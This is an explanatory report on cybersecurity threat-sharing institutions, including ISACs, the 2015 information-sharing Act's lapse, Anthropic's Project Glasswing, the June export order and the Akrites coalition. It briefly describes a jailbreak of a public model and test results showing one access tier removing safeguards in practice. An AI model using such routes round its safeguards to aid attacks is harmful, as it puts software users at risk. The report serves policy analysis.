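Suppose two firms would each spend $3 million on security if they worked alone, because beyond that point another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected losses. Now suppose they share what they learn, and every dollar one firm spends does the other as much good as 50 cents of its own. Each firm still wants $3 million worth of protection, but it can now get that by spending $2 million, since the other's $2 million adds the equivalent of $1 million. In general, if each dollar one firm spends is worth *s* dollars to the other, each firm spends 1/(1 + *s*) of what it would have spent alone.

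In this version, both firms take the whole gain from sharing as savings, so neither is any safer. To minimize their combined costs, each would have to count the losses its spending prevents at the other firm too, and keep spending until the last dollar prevented only 67 cents of its own losses. In the economists' fuller model, sharing can raise or lower security, and they derive the conditions for each.

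In this model, firms also have a reason not to share. The information that firm A sends protects firm B, and A gains only the hope that B will keep sending its own. A therefore does best by receiving information and sending none. If B reasons the same way, nobody shares and both go back to spending $3 million. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that sharing won't last without some added incentive.

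One such incentive is the threat of exclusion. Suppose the others' reports are worth $10,000 a month to a member, and sending its own costs $1,000 in staff time and legal review. If the center cuts off anyone who stops contributing, the standard repeated-game model predicts that the member will keep contributing as long as it values next month at least a tenth as much as this one, a threshold equal to the cost divided by the benefit. The threat works only if somebody can see who contributes and is willing to expel those who don't. AIS expelled nobody for silence, and participants who sent less received just as much.

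Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding competition for customers. In their model, better security increases demand for a firm's product, and sharing and security spending reinforce each other. Sharing is worth most to large firms and in industries whose products are close substitutes. This is surprising, since close competitors seem to have the most reason to keep quiet, but it fits the reputation of the banks' center. Banks also differ from water utilities in other ways, though, since regulators watch them closely and criminals attack them constantly.

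The AIS data fit the free-riding prediction very well, with 1% of participants contributing in one year and 3% in the next, but other causes could also explain these low rates. Some participants told the auditors that their file formats were incompatible or that they didn't know how to send anything back, and CISA had no full-time staff on the program in 2017 or 2018. Others may have had nothing to send. The audits also don't record what participants spent on security, so they can't show whether sharing replaces spending, as in the 2003 model, or encourages it, as in the 2005 one.

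Automated sharing can remove nearly all the work of reporting. The platform that revived AIS in 2024 passes on indicators as its own customers contribute them, so nobody at those companies has to write a separate report for the government. After a member agrees once, the states' center collects data automatically, and it now covers about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors on its members' networks. But this works only for what a sensor can recognize. Someone still has to choose to pass on an engineer's hunch about what the attackers are after.

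### Antitrust, lawsuits and the 2015 Act

Lawyers have advised companies against sharing information for two main reasons. Competitors can break antitrust law if the information they exchange helps them coordinate prices or output. A company that describes its security problems to others may also give evidence to its regulator or to customers who want to sue it. In 1998, the Clinton white paper called for studies of liability and other legal obstacles.

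In a joint policy statement in April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. They reasoned that this information is usually technical, and that competitors can't learn prices or business plans from a malicious internet address. The agencies said they would consider why firms were sharing, what they shared, and what safeguards kept sensitive business information out. The Justice Department had told an electric power research group much the same in 2000. But the statement only describes how the two agencies intend to enforce the law, and private parties can still sue.

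The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of December 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing threat indicators or defensive measures, provided they follow its rules, and exempts such sharing between private companies from antitrust law. Shared information is also exempt from public-records requests, and companies that share it don't lose legal privilege, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy. The law firm Hunton adds that the Act limits how regulators can use the information. In return, companies have to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. The Act's definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities and methods of exploiting them, so it probably covers flaws found by AI models as well as those used by attackers.

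Organizations shared threat information before the Act. ISACs had existed for 16 years by then, and the Conficker Working Group formed in 2009 without any special protection. In 2025 GAO wrote that before the Act, organizations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information. That can't be true of sharing in general, but it is more plausible for automated sharing with the government. The Act probably matters most for routine exchanges that a cautious lawyer would otherwise stop, and less in emergencies, when engineers tend to start talking before anyone consults a lawyer.

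Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and it expired on September 30, 2025. Since then lawmakers have renewed it only for short periods:

- On November 12, 2025, the bill that reopened the government after a shutdown extended it to January 30, 2026.
- On February 3, 2026, a spending law extended it to September 30, 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that this renewal reached back to the original expiry, which closed the gaps in the record.
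- A stopgap bill in September moved the date to December 11, 2026.

On December 5, 2026, the protections had six days left. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The renewal is stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

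Sharing remained legal during the lapse, but the Act no longer protected new sharing. Information shared before the expiry date stayed covered. CISA said it had no immediate plans to shut AIS down, though its officials expected the volume to fall. It is unclear how many companies stopped sharing. In November 2025 Cybersecurity Dive doubted that those companies would start again for an extension of about two months, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse. The renewal was retroactive, so it protected companies that had kept sharing during the lapse, but it could not make up for warnings that other companies had not sent.

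### The states' center loses its funding

The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments. In March 2025 the federal government announced a $10 million cut. Emergency money kept the MS-ISAC going until September 30, when federal support ended, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). The 2015 Act expired the same day.

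According to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026), the center's membership fell after it began charging fees, from 18,574 organizations, including every state and territory, to 5,618 by mid-June 2026. Of the 56 states and territories, 23 remained. Fifteen states pay for all of their localities, which make up just over half of the remaining members. When Washington State left because of a budget deficit, nearly 500 local bodies also lost access. Kentucky left after deciding that membership was not an effective return on investment.

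About 70% of members left within nine months after membership stopped being free. Some couldn't pay, others had already fixed their budgets for the year, and few had time to plan. The drop therefore overstates how many thought the service worthless, but it shows how much of the membership depended on it being free.

The center's supply of data barely changed. John Gilligan, who heads the Center for Internet Security, said that its threat information was as good as before, and the article reports only slight dips in each of its main data sources. The organization's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* even describes some of the effects as positive. The organization has an interest in reassuring paying members, but if it is roughly right that the data held up, most of those who left had been contributing little, like most participants in AIS. The loss then falls mainly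 on the former members, who no longer receive the alerts.

Free riding is a poor reason to cut off small local governments. A company that free rides saves money at its competitors' expense, but a small county that never reports anything mostly just needs help, and its hospital or water system is no less exposed because the county has little to offer in return. MS-ISAC still gives free or discounted membership to 254 of its 1,592 smallest members. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a bill to restore the federal money, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026), and state and local governments can now use federal cybersecurity grants to pay the fees.

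### AI models that find flaws

ISACs were built to share evidence of attacks. Attackers have usually not yet used a flaw that an AI model finds, so there is no malicious address to block and no victim to warn the others. Sending details of the flaw to several thousand ISAC members would also end the embargo. An ISAC therefore has little to do early in the process and is more useful once a patch exists, when thousands of organizations need to know whether they run the software and how urgent the fix is.

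In September 2026, five months after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot with OpenAI (Fox-Sowell, *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*, 2026). State and local governments will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their own systems and decide which to fix first (SC Media, *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot*, 2026). Many of these governments have fewer than five people working on security, so a model that ranks 200 known problems could be more useful to them than one that finds another 2,000. The pilot is meant to test whether the technology helps at all.

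If a jump in AI capability lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch within hours, an indicator from the first victim loses value quickly, because the next victims may be hit the same day. Attackers with AI can also easily vary their software and addresses, which makes any list of old ones less useful. Information about methods, such as which kinds of server the attackers look for and what they do once inside, should stay useful longer. Participants in AIS said they were missing this kind of context.

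### Speed or acquaintance

The National Council of ISACs, the centers' own association, says in *About ISACs* that many centers have a record of sharing useful information faster than the government does. It gives no figures, and being faster than the government is an easy standard to meet. The bank attacks partly support the claim, but Log4Shell does not, since defenders got much of their early information from social media and a public list.

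A standing center seems to be faster when an attacker moves through one industry using the same methods, as in 2012, because the people who need the warning are already on its list and can act on it themselves. When a threat affects every industry at once and the remedy depends on domain registries or a few volunteer programmers, the center only repeats what its members have already read.

A standing center also does less visible work that cannot be rushed, such as having people sign confidentiality agreements and checking phone numbers before an emergency. ICANN lacked these preparations in 2009, when it had to reach the country registries. Government security clearances also need to be in place beforehand. In 2024, CISA had 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector, which let them hear classified warnings when needed.

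Standing centers also help their members get to know one another. In 2001 GAO studied organizations with experience in sharing sensitive information. All of them named trust as the essential ingredient and said it took time and personal relationships to build. Disaster researchers found the same among relief groups. At an ISAC's annual meetings and workshops, a security chief at one bank learns whom to trust at another. The evidence that emergency groups grow out of these meetings is indirect, because accounts of such groups describe members as knowing one another but seldom record where they met.

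Almost all ISACs are organized by industry, so these relationships mostly connect banks with other banks, or utilities with other utilities. Through the center, a bank's security chief may know 50 counterparts at other banks but nobody who maintains the free software that all 50 banks run.

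## Project Glasswing, a coalition built around one company's AI model

Project Glasswing brought together a bank, three rival cloud companies, two rival security firms and the foundation that supports Linux, a mix that no single industry's ISAC would have included. They had one AI model in common, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic, which developed the model, ran the project, chose its members and published most of the figures on its results.

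Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Its skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every other leading lab was also pursuing, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic reports that the model found nearly all of the software flaws without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, free software that many programs use to handle video, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

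Anthropic kept the model from the public because it had no safeguards strong enough to stop people from using it in attacks. The news got out about two weeks early, when a misconfigured system exposed a draft blog post. By the launch on April 7, 2026, many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The defenders against Conficker and Log4Shell started work when attackers could already exploit the flaws. Here, the new capability appeared first inside a company that wanted to help defenders, so Anthropic could give them a head start, but only until another developer built a comparable model.

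### Members, money and terms

The 11 launch partners included three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), two chip makers (Nvidia and Broadcom) and a bank, JPMorgan Chase. The others were Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once the credits run out, partners pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) the model reads and $125 for every million it writes.

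Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. These groups support the people who would have to fix the open-source flaws, and the credits were worth 25 times as much as the donations. That ratio overstates the imbalance, because partners can also use the model to write patches and the credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value.

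The partners had their own reasons to join. Zemlin (2026), the head of the Linux Foundation, wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that the best security tools had always gone to organizations with large budgets, and that maintainers would get this one free. Security firms also had a commercial interest. Salmon (2026) quotes George Kurtz, the head of CrowdStrike, in *Anthropic launches Glasswing AI cyber coalition with partners* as saying that AI was creating more demand for security than anything since companies moved to the cloud.

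Anthropic alone decides whom to admit. Each partner scans its own software, and sometimes open-source code, and uses its own staff to repair its own code. Partners share information and good practices with one another "to the extent they're able", so each firm judges how much to reveal. Anthropic committed to a public report within 90 days and published an update in May, after 45 days.

This design avoids much of what made the Conficker Working Group difficult to run. Nobody has to persuade a competitor to take on a task, and members seldom need to agree on anything. The free-rider problem is also weaker, because a company that fixes its own product gets much of the benefit itself. But none of this helps with open-source code that all the partners use but don't own.

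Anthropic scans that code itself and passes the results to six outside security firms. A firm tries to reproduce each suspected flaw and judges how severe it is. If the flaw is real, the reviewers check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainers. Some maintainers asked not to wait for this review, so Anthropic sends them its findings directly.

### The May funnel

On May 22, Anthropic published its first results from more than 1,000 open-source projects.

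| Stage | Flaws | What the share means |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspected by the model** | 23,019 | |
| **Rated high or critical by the model** | 6,202 | 27% of suspected flaws |
| **Of those, checked by people** | 1,752 | 28% of flaws rated high or critical |
| **Real** | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| **Real, and confirmed as high or critical** | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |
| **High or critical, and reported to maintainers** | 530 | Includes some unchecked flaws |
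| **Of those, patched** | 75 | 14% of those reported |

About nine in ten of the flaws that reviewers checked were real, but only about six in ten were serious. Anthropic applied the second rate to all 6,202 flaws and estimated that nearly 3,900 were high or critical. This estimate assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones. If the reviewers started with the most convincing cases, the true number is lower.

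The 530 reported flaws include 175 unchecked findings that the model had rated high or critical, so not all of the 530 are among the 1,094 confirmed flaws. The 175 came from a set of 1,129 unchecked findings that Anthropic had sent to maintainers at their request. In May, another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity were still waiting for Anthropic to report them, which is more than the number that had reached maintainers.

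Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched so few flaws: the 90 days its policy allowed them had barely begun for most reports, some fixes were unannounced, and maintainers were overloaded. The last two reasons also affect the later totals. The maintainers' requests for slower reporting explain the queue better than they explain the 14%, because slower reporting reduces the number of flaws maintainers receive, not the share they fix.

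The two-week average for patching a serious flaw probably covers only the flaws that maintainers had finished patching. That would leave out those that take longer to patch, which may be why the average looks inconsistent with a rate of 14%.

Maintainers patched a smaller share of the less serious flaws. By the same day, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. Excluding the serious flaws leaves 1,066, of which maintainers had patched 22, or 2%. They seem to have fixed the dangerous flaws first, which was sensible given how overloaded they were.

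By November, the 90 days had run out on everything reported in May, so the window could no longer explain why any of those flaws remained unpatched. Anthropic counted 629 patches on November 2. Even if every one of them had fixed a flaw reported by May 22, about 60% of those 1,596 reports would still have been open, though some may have been duplicates that Anthropic later struck out. Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of known patches by about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic stopped reporting. Silent fixes and flaws that maintainers have decided to leave alone make the real backlog smaller, but the window was evidently a minor reason for it and the shortage of people the main one.

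### Flaws in the partners' own code

In the first month, the partners also found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, separate from the 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source projects. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

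While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla pays engineers to work on it, so the quick fixes are consistent with Anthropic's explanation that companies patch faster because they use their own staff.

By October Anthropic claimed a much larger total. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws found by the project between April and July, plus another 5,500 from open-source scanning through October. Anthropic had so far rated more than 33,000 of these flaws high or critical. It based the count on a survey that only some partners answered and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

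Multiplying by five is risky because partners that found many flaws had more reason to answer the survey, and those that didn't answer may have found fewer. Verified flaws also haven't necessarily been fixed. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access is better evidence because it used vulnerabilities that companies had publicly disclosed.

### Expansion, and an order from Washington

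On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a common criterion, that a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members.

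Later that month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was as capable as Mythos, but its safeguards passed questions about hacking to a weaker model. Glasswing members were to get Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards removed.

On June 12, Anthropic received a US export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak Anthropic had seen amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and it had turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that other public models could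 do the same and that no developer could prevent every jailbreak. The government had given its evidence only verbally, so outsiders could not judge whether its concern went further.

A member of the coalition may have prompted the order. According to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic cleared to release Claude Mythos 5 to over 100 US institutions*, most reports trace the government's concern to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told the Treasury secretary about the jailbreak. Amazon was a launch partner and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud. If the reports are right, joining the coalition did not commit partners to settling security concerns among themselves before going to the government.

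The order named only the two newest models, so its effect on partners depended on which version they had. Cisco and the security consultancy Dragos confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* notes that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have the model. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* lists it among the participants that lost access, while Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* reports that ENISA had an invitation but could not get in after the order.

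The Commerce Department lifted its controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, which its letter called "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on June 30 that the government had lifted all the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to selected US organizations, and Anthropic had to coordinate with the government before giving access to its other partners in the US and abroad, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

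Controlling access through the model's developer was efficient, but it also made Glasswing easy for someone else to halt. Defenders against Conficker had to persuade many registries one at a time, which was slow, but no single government could have stopped them all. Glasswing's partners in 15 countries lost access to the newest model within hours because of one letter.

The shutdown did give the partners a shared project. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members began drafting a standard for judging how bad a jailbreak is, because none existed.

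### From invitations to access tiers

In August Anthropic began offering the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a patch or an alert, so the customer cannot ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic also put up $35 million in credits for open-source security, in addition to supporting joint repair efforts such as Akrites. By then it was expanding Glasswing in collaboration with the US government, giving priority to critical infrastructure operators that had strict security controls.

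On October 6 Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for models with fewer safeguards, into three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malicious software and responding to break-ins.
- Red Team Access adds attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to the test.
- Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, for a small number of organizations. Glasswing's members moved into this tier.

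Anthropic tested the tiers with 50 tasks that simulate parts of a cyberattack. For ordinary users of Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. On this test, Defense Access was almost as restrictive as ordinary access for tasks that look like attacks, while Red Team Access removed the safeguards in practice. Much therefore depends on how well Anthropic vets applicants for Red Team Access.

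Glasswing began as a coalition with a named list of partners and ended its first half-year as the top tier of a customer program.

### OpenAI's rival scheme

OpenAI runs competing efforts, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. Trusted Access for Cyber gives security professionals who verify their identity access to models that refuse fewer of their requests. Anyone who does defensive work can apply, whereas Glasswing started with organizations that Anthropic had picked for the importance of their software. Open applications reach small firms and independent researchers sooner, but the developer has to vet many more people, and a person's identity is weak evidence of their intentions. Anthropic's three tiers also take applications, which has made the two companies' approaches more similar.

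Having two schemes weakens the objection that one firm decides who gets help, since a defender whom Anthropic turns down can try OpenAI. It is less helpful to maintainers, who may now get reports of the same flaw from users of both companies' models.

Both companies also depended on the US government's consent. In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners ahead of a wider release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes both this request and the restrictions on Anthropic. Defenders worried about Anthropic's standing with Washington would have been no safer relying on OpenAI that month.

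### A private gatekeeper

When Glasswing launched, Platformer quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's remark that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known program. Platformer, whose writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee, worried that thieves now had much more reason to steal the model. Alex Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook, told Platformer the project was "a big deal, and really necessary", because he expected freely downloadable models to be as good at finding bugs in about six months.

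The objection is strongest on accountability. Anthropic has described its criteria only in general terms and has not published the June members' names, so outsiders cannot check how it applied the criteria. Withholding the names has a security benefit, because a list would show attackers which companies probably have new, unrepaired flaws. But a company that Anthropic rejects has no independent body to appeal to.

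Anthropic said at the launch that an independent organization, with members from business and government, might eventually be the best place for the work. It had also briefed US officials in advance. The project has since moved further into Anthropic's own customer program, and the government has gained a say in who joins. After the June order, the government's influence favored American institutions, so handing the choice to a government would not have made it neutral. A public release would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders, while withholding it from everyone would have wasted the head start. Some selection was hard to avoid, which left open who should do the selecting and whether they should have to explain their decisions.

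### Firms left outside

Julian Totzek-Hallhuber of the security company Veracode complained in April that most organizations could not use the model and so could not test the claims made about it. Partners would also learn sooner how to work with such models. Zemlin answers that when maintainers get the tools free, everyone who runs their code benefits. But users benefit only if they install the patches, and only as far as maintainers can keep up, which the funnel suggests is not very far.

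Patches can leave outsiders worse off for a while. When a partner fixes hundreds of flaws in a product, attackers can study the patches to find the weaknesses in any copy that hasn't been updated. Customers therefore have to install the updates quickly, and a small water utility may lack the staff that a large bank has to do this.

The head start was shorter than Anthropic had expected. In June it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Zhipu's model came close within four months, so Stamos's guess was more accurate. Outsiders and attackers could then run a strong model themselves.

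### Who does the counting

Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive numbers, and it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only weeks before the June order. It does give outsiders one way to check its claims. For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. The code reveals nothing about the flaw, but changing even one word of the description would produce a different code. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the description, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the company wrote the description before publishing the hash. This does not show that the flaw is serious, and on November 2 the published hashes covered 7,349 of 37,966 findings.

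The harshest outside review is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, whose company sells vulnerability data. Garrity credited Anthropic with 442 entries in the public CVE catalog of vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Anthropic had marked just 217 findings on its list as fixed, 15 more than in early September, and 1,670 as duplicates.

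Some of these numbers are weaker than they look. Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, but most of those findings are suspected flaws that nobody has reviewed or reported to a maintainer. Anthropic's dashboard counted 629 patches on the same day, and the difference may be partly due to delay, since Anthropic reveals a finding's details only when the disclosure period ends. The 442 entries leave out much of what partners found in their own products. The number of exploited flaws would also be low if the project were succeeding, because its purpose is to fix flaws before attackers use them. Garrity's figures on duplicates are harder to dismiss, since every duplicate that reached a maintainer took up somebody's time.

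He also doubts Anthropic's figure that 94% of reviewed findings are real. Anthropic's definition includes bugs already reported and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix, so a finding can count as "real" without being of any use to the person who receives it.

In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that maintainers can run on request, sorting through the findings themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and published 34, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of those, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and had nine left to assess, so 24% of the 25 he had judged were vulnerabilities. No outside firm had filtered these reports first, and one project proves little about the other 679 that have received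 them. But the gap between 94% and 24% gives a rough idea of how much work the outside firms had been doing, which maintainers must do themselves when reports come to them directly.

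## Open-source coalitions of mid-2026

The flaws that Glasswing's partners found in open-source code went to maintainers who already had more reports than they could handle. Poireault dates their complaints about the volume to the spring of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI released coding agents that anyone could run on a project. By the summer of 2026, banks, cloud companies and security firms were forming groups to sort the reports and write the fixes.

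### From worthless reports to too many real ones

Early on, most AI-written reports were worthless. People told a model to look for flaws and forwarded whatever it produced, which developers called "AI slop". Curl paid a bounty for real flaws, so people could earn money by sending reports and lost nothing if the reports were wrong. Daniel Stenberg ended the bounty for good in January 2026.

Removing the reward discourages junk but doesn't stop people who have found a real flaw, and their reports soon became the bigger problem. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of OpenSSF, told Poireault that the reports improved in the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's restricted programs appeared. In two other interviews, Sonatype's *Defending Open Source in the Age of AI* and TFiR's *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours*, he put the change in January or February.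 According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he described a rise in credible reports in March, which fits the earlier date. If the earlier date is right, models that anyone could buy were already good enough to find real flaws before Glasswing began.

A real flaw takes more work than a fake one because somebody has to fix it. Robinson estimates that developers spend two to eight hours on an average report, since they have to understand the problem, work out how an attacker would use it and design a patch. OpenSSL's developers, whose free encryption software is used by much of the web, said in August that their security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to about 70. At Robinson's rate, the monthly work would have risen from 18 to 72 hours to between 140 and 560 hours, the equivalent of one to three and a half people working full time. The real load may be lower, because some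 of the 70 were only enquiries and his rate is an impression.

Linux's problem was duplicate reports, which Torvalds had complained about in May. Public mailing lists also filled up. In June, David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation proposed a separate list for AI-found flaws, and Beucler, who works on long-term support for Debian, suggested grouping notices so that one project would not post ten in a row. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* reports that the public CVE catalog had 88,601 new vulnerabilities by October 29, 125.3% more than a year earlier.

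Robinson has seen a smaller version of this before. About eight years ago, many people took up fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input until it crashes, and sent projects 700-page reports of the results. He recalls that everybody thought it was the end of the world, and it wasn't. But he says the newest models can combine several flaws into a working attack, so ignoring their reports is riskier than ignoring fuzzing reports.

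### Akrites

The Linux Foundation announced Akrites, a shared response team for flaws in open-source software, on June 25, 2026. In its launch statement, the Linux Foundation (2026) named 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as one. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Google, Citi, JPMorgan Chase, Ericsson, Vodafone and several firms that sell tools for securing open-source code.

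According to TFiR, Robinson, who became Akrites' chief technology officer, traces the idea for Akrites to a plan that OpenSSF drew up after Log4Shell. The plan included an incident response team, but nobody thought it urgent enough to build. Then Glasswing and OpenAI's program gave large companies strong models, and those companies found hundreds or thousands of flaws in code they did not own, with nowhere to send them. The pressure to act therefore came mostly from these companies, although maintainers had been complaining for a year.

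Each Akrites member must lend one to ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on its membership tier (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, provided the first money. By about September Akrites had 24 members, which implies between 24 and 240 engineers, though it is unclear how much time they give. The Conficker group had to rely on volunteers, and the government's indicator exchange let companies join without contributing. Akrites's contribution requirement solves the free-rider problem among members, but a company that never joins still gets the patches.

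On the public mailing list oss-security, where developers discuss flaws in free software, Akrites' staff and others have described four stages that a report goes through:

1. **Intake.** A company or researcher sends a finding privately. The platform builds on VINCE, software that CERT/CC developed in 2020 for coordinating vulnerability reports.
2. **Merging and checking.** AI models group the reports that describe the same bug, and engineers confirm that it is real.
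3. **Repair.** The team prepares a clear description, a demonstration that triggers the bug, tests that show it present and then gone, and a patch. The maintainers can accept the patch or write their own.
4. **Release.** The project publishes the fix, and Akrites publicizes it with a catalog number and a severity score, so that companies' security tools can find the affected software.

Robinson said in August that thousands of reports had already come in and that about 30% were duplicates. At that rate, merging duplicates would spare maintainers about 300 of every 1,000 reports, or 600 to 2,400 hours at his average of two to eight hours per report. The real saving is smaller, because maintainers quickly recognize new reports of a bug they have already fixed. He also hopes that good preparation will cut the time for each remaining report to an hour or two, but nobody has measured this yet.

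Akrites does some of this work with AI. Robinson prefers models whose weights are public, because his team can adapt them and does not have to send details of unpatched flaws to another company's service. Nobody can withdraw such a model the way Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 two weeks before Akrites launched.

### What maintainers and users get from Akrites

Some developers were wary of Akrites. In a discussion on oss-security, one critic had heard that Akrites would publish its own version of any project that was slow to fix a flaw. Wheeler (2026), who doesn't work on Akrites, pointed out that it had promised to act as "maintainer of last resort" only where a package has no active maintainer. But the launch statement doesn't define "active", so Akrites could mistake a volunteer who takes three months off for one who has quit.

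Francis Perron, who directs the response team, wrote in the same discussion that Akrites would involve maintainers early in developing a fix. Perron (2026) also wrote that his team would check a finding and have a patch ready "before any disclosure". Schaumann (2026) asked whether the two promises conflict, and to some extent they do. If Akrites waits until the patch is ready, outsiders will write it for code they don't know well, and the maintainer, who might have seen in minutes that the bug was harmless, will hear last. If it tells maintainers sooner, it sends them the unfinished reports it was set up to spare them. Perron expects exceptions for projects that work differently. Preferences do vary, as some maintainers who dealt with Anthropic had asked for its unchecked findings.

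Akrites' last-resort service is also limited to the latest version of a package, while companies often run old versions for years. HeroDevs (2026), which sells support for open-source software that its maintainers have retired, joined on September 2 and presumably sees a business in supporting the versions Akrites leaves out.

In their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, Akrites' founders call confidentiality non-negotiable and compare an undisclosed flaw in a widely used package to a weapon. The closest thing to a published rule on confidentiality is the *Security Policy* of OSS-SIRT, OpenSSF's response team, which covers flaws in the team's own code. The team marks every case red under the Traffic Light Protocol and shares it only with people who need to know. It acknowledges a report within two business days, assesses it within ten, and aims to publish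 within 90 days.

The people who check the cases include engineers on loan from banks, cloud companies and security firms, who may learn of a flaw in software their employer runs weeks before the public does. The launch statement doesn't say whether they may warn their employer. It says Akrites will help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can target them. Giving these operators a patch early means more people know about the flaw while it is still secret, but if they get it on release day, they have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw, like everyone else.

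JPMorgan's security chief, Pat Opet, wants Akrites to measure success by how many systems have installed its patches rather than how many patches it publishes. The founders adopted that standard in Akrites' letter. It's the right measure, but the data is hard to collect because Akrites, like Log4j's maintainers, won't know who uses most of the packages it repairs.

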